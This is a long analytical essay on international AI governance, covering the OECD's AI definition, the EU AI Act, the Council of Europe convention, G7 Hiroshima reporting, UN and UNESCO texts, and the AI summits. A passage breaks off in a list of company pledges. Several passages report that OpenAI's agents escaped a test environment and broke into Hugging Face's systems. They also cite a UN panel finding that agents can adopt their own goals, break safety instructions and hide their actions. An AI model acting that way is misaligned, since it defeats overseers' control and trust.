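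In April 2021 the European Commission proposed defining AI as software that used any technique on a list that included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. Member governments narrowed the list in December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament dropped the list and chose wording based on the OECD's. The OECD adopted its revised definition on 8 November, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal, and the EU's final AI Act follows it with small changes. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI".

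The EU's drafts also influenced the OECD's text. The Commission's draft had included "content" among a system's outputs two and a half years before the OECD did. Parliament had already written "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in June. The OECD acknowledges that it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international processes. Officials in Brussels and Paris were revising their texts at the same time, and the texts became more alike. Even so, the Commission and the member governments gave up the list of techniques they had preferred, as the focal-point account predicts.

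The Convention's official commentary states that the drafters took the definition from the OECD's November text. Colorado's legislature used nearly the same words in its 2024 AI law.

Governments could accept the definition easily because it imposes no duties until a legislature adds them. The EU requires testing and documentation for some AI systems, Colorado's law was aimed at discrimination, and another country could use the same definition in a law that subsidises AI. Legislators who find it too broad can add exemptions. Companies also benefit from a single definition because they don't have to work out separately for each market whether a product counts as AI. Governments and companies therefore care more about sharing a definition than about its exact wording. Parravano and Poulsen's players coordinated best under similar conditions.

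Values are harder to adopt than definitions. A government that took the OECD's words on fairness and privacy seriously might have to change how its police or welfare offices use AI. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, argues that AI rules depend on the culture, politics and existing law around them, and that this limits how far lawmakers can transplant them between countries. Yet he builds his own definition around the OECD's.

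### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Framework Convention would also turn some of the values into law. Governments that join must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. They must also assess risks, provide legal remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and set up independent oversight. The convention largely exempts national security.

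The Convention opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, twenty states and the EU had signed it by 23 October 2026. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU's Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and binds no one, including the EU, until it enters into force about three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are.

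Companies may notice little difference even after the Convention enters into force. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, which already binds them, so ratification seems to add few duties for companies in the EU.

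### From eleven principles to a questionnaire

The OECD's principles also led to guidance for companies. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders of the G7 met in Hiroshima and started a process on generative AI. By December the G7 had agreed 11 guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. The code expands the principles into 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what the system can and cannot do, protecting it against theft and attack, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

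In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies applied the code and asked the OECD to work out a way to do it. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). It launched the public version in February 2025.

Companies that took part in the first round answered 39 questions about how they identify risks, manage and secure their systems, inform the public, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and pursue wider benefits. The OECD published their answers in full.

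The first round produced 25 reports. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had publicly listed another 35, most of them under a revised questionnaire it launched in May. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported in the first round, but Meta and xAI did not.

Organisations seem more likely to report when their own government encourages them. Japan started the process, and nine of the first 25 reports came from Japanese organisations and none from French ones. In 2026 France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new version, and French organisations filed ten of the 35 reports. At that launch the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. By the end of November only about 20 of them had a new report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may just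 be late.

### One company's answers

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains the company's answers to a set of questions based on the principles. The table pairs three of the OECD's principles with related questions and Anthropic's answers, all shortened.

| OECD principle | Question to the company | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks | How do you define and classify risks, such as unreasonable ones? | See the section on identifying risks on our website |
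| People should know when they are dealing with AI | How do you let users know? | Reminders at sign-up and in conversations, and notices in the terms of service |
| Organisations should manage risk systematically | Do you train staff in your risk policies? | Yes: security and privacy training at hiring and every year, and teaching on our scaling policy |

The answer about users is the easiest to check because anyone can open an account and look for the reminders. Outsiders cannot check the answer about training, but it is specific enough for an employee to contradict. The answer about risk contains no definition. When asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks, Anthropic replied "yes". In more than 30 of its 39 answers, the company did little more than refer readers to its own web pages.

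The linked pages contain substantive information, including the policy that sets out when Anthropic will add safeguards to more capable models. But Anthropic can edit the pages at any time, so the report does not preserve what the company was promising in April 2025. Comparing Anthropic with other companies is also hard when its answers are on its own website in its own format.

The OECD's new questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, deals with part of this problem. It has checkboxes, so readers can count how many companies use a given practice. It also has a separate question on how a company decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", with a note that refers to the thresholds companies promised at the Seoul summit to set.

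Tick boxes make reports easier to compare but not more reliable. For example, a company can tick a box to claim that it uses "isolated and secure test environments", but the tick doesn't show how well they work. Such environments can fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July 2026.

### Who checks the answers

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. Organisations themselves attest that their answers are accurate. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for acting against its report, but it has no inspectors to detect this. It also warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

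The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports, in which organisations described their own practices, and concluded that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail, and AI tools for studying how models behave. Larger developers had more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often shared information in client contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

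Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, were more critical. They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some companies with the most public scrutiny and the most staff to answer questions gave less detail than smaller ones. Answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something.

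Companies with weaker practices have reason to resist clearer comparisons, as Bogen and colleagues point out, though those that compete for a reputation for safety might be expected to want them. Companies also have some influence over the questions. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that helped develop the first version, and fewer than half of them then filed a report. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft worked on the second version through a similar group.

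Reporting may still improve a company's internal practices. Staff who have to answer 39 questions may discover that nobody is responsible for one of the subjects, and Bogen and colleagues list clearer responsibilities and the discovery of gaps among the benefits. But they had no measure of safety before and after reporting, and organisations that volunteer may already have been better run. The reports do less for trust between rivals. An unverified report, like the joint declaration in the assurance game, should barely raise a competitor's confidence, because a company that skips its tests could file the same report.

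### Would the laws have looked the same?

The EU would very probably have passed something like the AI Act without the OECD's principles. *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison 2024), a study of the EU's part in spreading AI ethics norms, quotes a Commission strategy from April 2018, before the OECD had decided to form its expert group. In it, the Commission planned its own ethics guidelines and claimed that European rules could "set the global standard". By the end of that year, the EU's plan for AI included an ambition to bring "Europe's ethical approach to the global stage" (Harrison 2024, appendix).

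The EU's expert group published its final guidelines in April 2019, six weeks before OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation. The AI Act's preamble refers to seven principles from those guidelines. Many of the Act's procedures, such as checking products before they go on sale and putting the CE mark on those that pass, come from older European product safety law. In April 2024, after its Parliament had already approved the Act, the EU announced that it would formally adhere to the Recommendation (Council of the EU, *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

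This evidence has limits, because the EU takes part in the OECD's work and many EU member states also belong to the OECD. Gasser describes a great deal of "cross-pollination" between lawmakers through committees, conferences and informal calls. Publication dates show that the EU had the aim and the plan before the OECD had a text, but they cannot show where an idea began if the same officials carry ideas between the two organisations.

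Without the OECD's definition of an AI system, EU negotiators would still have had to reconcile the drafts of the Commission, the member governments and Parliament, and the law's definition might well have kept a list of techniques. The Convention's drafters would have had to write their own definition. They would probably still have chosen much the same values, since the Council of Europe has worked on human rights, democracy and the rule of law since 1949. When the Convention opened for signature, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, claimed some of the credit for the EU, posting that the European AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews.

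The OECD's influence is clearest in the Hiroshima reports. The G7 wrote its code to build on the OECD's principles, and a note to the first question in the 2026 questionnaire quotes the Recommendation directly. G7 ministers also needed someone to run the scheme, and the OECD had a standing committee, a network of experts and a public website tracking AI policy, all of which supported the Recommendation. Without them, the G7 could still have written a code, but it would have needed to find or create another body to collect the reports. The follow-up work that governments ordered in 2019 probably mattered as much here as the principles.

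Companies' accounts suggest that law has more effect on them. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that many of the first reports emphasise EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to follow EU rules elsewhere because they need the European market. If this is happening, the voluntary scheme's reports partly reflect the influence of a binding law.

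### A small, rich club

A common objection is that a few wealthy countries wrote these texts for everyone else. The OECD has 38 members and the G7 has seven. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, warn that outside standards may shape how developing countries use AI before those countries have defined their own. But they also see the Hiroshima Process as a flexible way for such countries to take part.

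Defenders reply that many countries outside the club chose to join. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, 46 governments had adopted the Recommendation by July 2021. The G20's endorsement brought in most of the largest developing economies, and the Hiroshima Process has a "Friends Group" of 57 countries. None of these governments had to accept the texts, and the OECD's principles are general enough to fit very different legal systems.

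The number of governments that have joined is better evidence of acceptance than of influence. Most of those that joined later accepted wording that others had already chosen, much as Schelling's players accepted a letter proposed to them. Governments with little money for AI policy may also have found it cheaper to adopt an existing text than to write one. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics has a stronger claim to represent the world, because nearly every government adopted it in 2021.

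Participation in the reporting scheme is narrower still. Of the 60 reports on the OECD's list, 56 came from organisations in its member countries. The other four came from two companies, one Indian and one Romanian, which each reported twice. No reports came from Africa or Latin America. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the Recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, cannot file reports.

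## The United Nations and UNESCO texts

Almost every country belongs to the United Nations, including China and the African and Latin American countries whose organisations have filed no reports with the OECD. A principle that all of them accept has a strong claim to represent the whole world. But it may have little content, because negotiators who want everyone's consent must satisfy the most reluctant government.

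### The countries outside the clubs

UN officials often defend this work with a count from *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the final report of an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General. The count covers seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States took part in all seven. Mills (2026) notes in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none, most of them in the global South.

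The figure of seven is less striking than it looks, because the G7 has only seven member countries and no others could have taken part in every initiative. The advisory body also left out UN texts such as UNESCO's, which nearly every government had accepted. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it includes both countries that the organisers never invited and countries that stayed away. Any government could have asked to adhere to the OECD's principles, for example, though some had nobody working on AI policy to suggest it. *An AI compact* (2025), an editorial in India's Business Standard, used the count to argue that much of the world has no voice in decisions that affect it directly.

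### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021. All 193 approved it, according to UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The United States, which had left in 2018, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The Recommendation is not legally binding, although *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes it as committing all 194 current members.

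Most of the ten principles in UNESCO's Recommendation, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, also appear on other lists, but some of its wording is much more precise than the OECD's. It says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China's government, which runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, accepted these terms. Nearly all governments could accept such precise wording because UNESCO has no power to inspect or penalise them, and members write their own reports on how they apply the Recommendation.

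UNESCO's main tool for putting the principles into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire on a country's laws, skills, infrastructure, economy and society. UNESCO launched it in December 2022 and says member states had asked for help working out where they stood. ITU reports that UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries by 2025, mainly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. That is just under a third of its members, and some of them had started an assessment but not finished it. Larger countries have since taken part, including India, which published its assessment in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

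Chile is the clearest case of policy following an assessment. It was among the first countries to complete one, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations, but the bill also sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was not the only influence. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes how El Salvador has also used its assessment to plan a national roadmap. The government's AI agency, which existed before the assessment, helped UNESCO carry it out.

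An assessment probably helps most in a country whose officials want to act but lack staff or expertise. It gives them a list of gaps and a reason to bring ministries together. It is less useful when a government understands the principles but prefers to ignore them.

### One American resolution and one Chinese

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, in July, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support.

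| | American-led, 21 March 2024 | Chinese-led, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* | *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* |
| **Scope** | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| **Words for acceptable AI** | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
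| **Aim shared by both** | Narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI | Narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI |
| **Wording its sponsor cared about** | Governments should "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Countries should promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

The United States and China both accepted that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", that it should serve development, and that poorer countries need help to use it. They could agree on this even though they wanted different things from the resolution. American diplomats could use its passage on human rights to criticise surveillance in China, and Chinese diplomats could use the word "non-discriminatory" to criticise American limits on exporting advanced chips, although the resolution does not mention those limits.

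The two resolutions leave out the subjects on which the two governments compete most directly. Neither covers military AI, limits what a model may be able to do, or calls on any government to accept inspections. Neither addresses the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. The result was an incompletely theorised agreement, in which governments accepted general principles without agreeing on what those principles require in particular cases, and no court exists to interpret them.

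### From a compact to two institutions

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN agreement. The UN describes the Compact as a "shared vision" of an open, safe and inclusive digital future. On AI, it calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach", as quoted in a letter to UN diplomats from Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group. The Compact's most concrete result was a decision to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments.

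The vision led fairly directly to institutions, but governments dropped much of the proposed design. The advisory body that produced the count of 118 had also recommended an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office inside the UN. In the Compact, governments committed to creating only the panel and the dialogue, which need little money and have no authority over anyone.

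In August 2025, again without a vote, the General Assembly set out the details of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one report a year along with shorter briefs. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard tends to fail but not that they should require a different one.

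The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all governments and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source models, and help for countries with little computing power, and so cover the main concerns of both 2024 resolutions. Each year two ambassadors chair the Dialogue and write a summary. The chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The Assembly may then decide whether either body continues.

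Governments narrowed the scope of the Panel and the Dialogue during the negotiations. In an earlier UN General Assembly draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact. By the draft of 17 July, that limit applied to everything the two bodies do. Governments left autonomous weapons to separate UN talks.

### The American objection

The United States let the resolution of August 2025 pass without calling for a vote. Six months later it tried to stop the Panel from starting work. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The UN's record of the meeting shows that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine objected to a Russian expert on the list, AP (2026)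 reports, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said her government would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

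The Panel has no authority over AI and may not even recommend a policy, so the objection to UN control is odd in this case. The worry about influence is more reasonable, since a panel that many governments treat as the neutral source of facts could affect their laws without legal power. The rules offer some protection by limiting each country to two experts, and the United States and China each have two.

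Two years earlier, the United States had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. An agreement that sustains a practice should survive a change of government in one country, but this one survived only partly. The Trump administration formally accepted the new bodies, then voted against the Panel's members and sent officials below ministerial rank to the first Dialogue.

### Two days in Geneva

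The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador had spoken of "tangible outcomes", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Her Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told IT-Online that he hoped the meeting would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

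Participants left Geneva without a joint text. In their summary, the chairs identified four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits. The third is that developers and governments should protect human rights, especially those of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. All four points were in earlier UN texts or would have fitted easily into them, and none assigns a task or sets a deadline.

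The preparations revealed more than the summary. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This disagreement does not follow the usual division between the United States and China. A government with few data centres and no AI companies has good reason to care more about access to the technology than about the behaviour of models it cannot build.

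Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private meeting of experts held later that month. Several participants thought the result was mixed but encouraging, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and governments have not yet authorised a third.

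### The Panel's first brief

The Panel has produced more than the Dialogue has. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, and its first full report is due in 2027. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it published a brief on the attack.

Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allowed it to. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that all three conditions were present in this incident, in a real system outside the laboratory. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been poor. The more serious concern was that current training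 methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions, and hide what they have done.

The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. At the launch, several members criticised apocalyptic language about AI. The Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said people should separate what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Another critic was a Google DeepMind executive. Her membership gives the Panel knowledge of how frontier developers work, but it also makes the disclosure rules important.

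The Panel's text is much sharper than anything governments agreed in Geneva because governments chose the Panel's members but do not approve its findings. No state could remove a sentence about an American company's training methods. But the Panel reviews existing research and cannot demand records from OpenAI, so it depends on what the company and outside investigators choose to publish.

The brief's effect on policy is hard to see so far. Guterres supported it and invited AI companies to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On the same day, 22 countries called for work on a new international institution for AI, but they must have drafted their text before the brief came out.

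### China's organisation

China supports a central role for the UN in AI, but it is also building its own organisation. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries that autumn. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with a provisional headquarters there. Chinese officials present it as a way to help other countries develop their own AI.

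The 29 signatures fall far short of a world organisation. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and called the event "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped poorer countries more by releasing open-source models than through diplomacy. That may be too dismissive, since the organisation has hardly begun and could still attract members by offering computing power or training. Governments would then have a practical reason to join that has little to do with its principles.

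The United States has been gathering its own group. In June 2026, at a summit on securing supplies of chips and minerals, it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Both groups are far smaller than the 163 countries represented in Geneva, but each can offer its members something they want, such as American chips or Chinese technical help, and the UN has very little of either.

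### Legitimacy and content

People who want AI governance to run through the UN argue that rules are legitimate only if those who live under them had a say. Most countries will use AI systems they did not build, and they will bear some of the damage if those systems fail. This extends Bostrom's fairness argument from sharing the profits to making the rules. Li Yan (2026), in *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the UN the "most universal, representative, and authoritative platform" for the subject. The practical argument for the UN is that governments are more likely to apply rules they helped to write, and that a developer has fewer places to move to if every country applies them.

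The opposing argument is that universal membership weakens the texts. If every government can block a text, it can be no stricter than the least willing government will accept. Agreement also takes time, which is a serious problem when AI systems change within months. Li Yan, who works at a Chinese state think tank and is not a critic of the UN, shares part of this concern and recommends "small cooperation" between a few parties to drive progress in the larger bodies.

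How much an absent member matters depends on the subject. Suppose we score a rule by multiplying its strictness, from 0 to 10, by the share of the relevant activity it covers. For rules about training frontier models, computing power is a reasonable measure of that activity. According to the Panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A rule of strictness 2 that every country accepts scores 2. A rule of strictness 6 that only the United States and China accept scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If every country except those two accepts the same rule, it scores 0.6.

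Population is a better measure for rules about how governments use AI on their own citizens. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people, so a rule of strictness 6 that every other country accepts scores about 4.7. UNESCO's near-universal membership is therefore valuable for governing AI in surveillance, schools and welfare offices, which its Recommendation covers. It helps much less with frontier AI, where the United States and China matter more than the other 191 governments.

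The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* makes a more hopeful case for going ahead without Washington. In November 2025 a broad group of G20 members backed a declaration in Johannesburg that linked AI to development, although the American delegation stayed away and Argentina did not endorse the text. The article argues that norms are hard to change once established, so the United States may end up following rules that others wrote. This has happened with product standards, where companies need access to foreign markets. It is less likely for rules on training models, unless the countries that agree on them also refuse to buy from developers who break them.

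Considerable evidence supports the argument that a large membership dilutes agreements. The 2024 resolutions avoided the subjects on which the great powers compete, governments narrowed the mandates of the two new bodies, and the Dialogue ended without an agreed text. But smaller groups of countries have not done much better. The OECD's principles are just as general, and the Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force. UNESCO's ban on mass surveillance is stricter than anything in the OECD's principles, but nobody enforces it, and a smaller membership would not have changed that.

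UN texts on AI have gained legitimacy more easily than they have imposed restraint, but recently legitimacy has become harder to gain too. In late November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia drafted it. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), from EconoTimes, reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. European governments had supported the Panel in February, so they may have objected more to Russia's text than to the UN's involvement. Still, the two resolutions of 2024 had passed without a vote.

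## The AI summits and the companies' safety pledges

While UN diplomats looked for wording that every country could accept, Britain started a separate series of summits on the narrower principle that companies should take special care with frontier AI before releasing it. Governments agreed to this principle at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but gave it less space in their joint statements at later summits. Meanwhile, companies made specific promises based on it, and the EU and California have since made some of those promises legally binding.

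### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments issued joint texts at all four summits.

| Summit | Emphasis of the text | Who accepted it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A "particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries attending |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety alongside innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries | China |
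| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | United States and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits "shared by humanity" | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments agreed that frontier developers have a special responsibility that includes testing their systems for safety. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, both accepted this. But the declaration also called for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and it set no specific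 duties or deadlines.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and make it pass through "gates" before release. Several participants thought companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The summit's participants left these ideas for the later summits in South Korea and France.

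In Seoul, ministers made a more concrete promise to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. An example of such a threshold is the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders' text published by the Australian government, does not list China among its parties. China did not join the ministers' statement either, although one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the companies' commitments.

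Governments did not have the thresholds ready for the Paris summit. Their summit statement, which is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but concentrated on access to AI, jobs and energy use. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling the summit a "missed opportunity".

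Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. It has seven pillars, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). One, on secure and trusted systems, covers safety, and others cover economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the week was stronger on investment than on binding commitments. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* quotes an Indian minister's claim of more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure spending.

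The shift from safety to opportunity probably had several causes. President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. As hosts, France wanted investment in European AI and India wanted wider access to the technology. The number of participants also grew, and most of the newcomers had no frontier developer, so they had the same reasons to put access to AI first as governments at the UN's Geneva meeting. The New Delhi text was easy for the United States to accept because it required no restraint from American companies.

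### What the summits built

Several institutions came out of the summits, but governments had planned some of them before agreeing to any declaration. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test advanced models and study their risks. Prime minister Rishi Sunak had announced it a week earlier, and it grew out of a taskforce his government set up that year. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. For both governments, the summit mainly provided an occasion and a deadline. The summits may have had more influence on the institutes that Japan, South Korea and Canada set up over the following year or so.

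The network of institutes is a clearer case of a declaration leading to an institution. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU supported closer coordination of AI safety research. Six months later, at a meeting in San Francisco, institutes and government offices formed an international network with ten members. They probably would not have done so then without the Seoul text.

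The word "safety" then disappeared from most of the names. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All three continued to work on testing.

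The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley. Britain proposed and commissioned the report, and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The other countries at the summit agreed to support the work. Britain could have paid for a report without the summit, but it might have struggled to get experts from so many countries onto the advisory panel. Bengio's team published an interim version before Seoul and full editions before Paris and New Delhi. The UN's scientific panel, which he co-chairs, now does similar work for a larger group of countries.

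At Bletchley, several governments and companies also agreed that governments would test new models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four major developers had not yet given the British institute pre-release access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements with the American institute that let its staff examine their models directly. These agreements were also voluntary, but they named the parties and described the access, unlike the Bletchley Declaration.

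### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the first joint promises to the White House in July 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. The companies intended these promises to last until regulations covered the same subjects.

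The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. According to a copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
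- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds;
- assign staff and money to this work;
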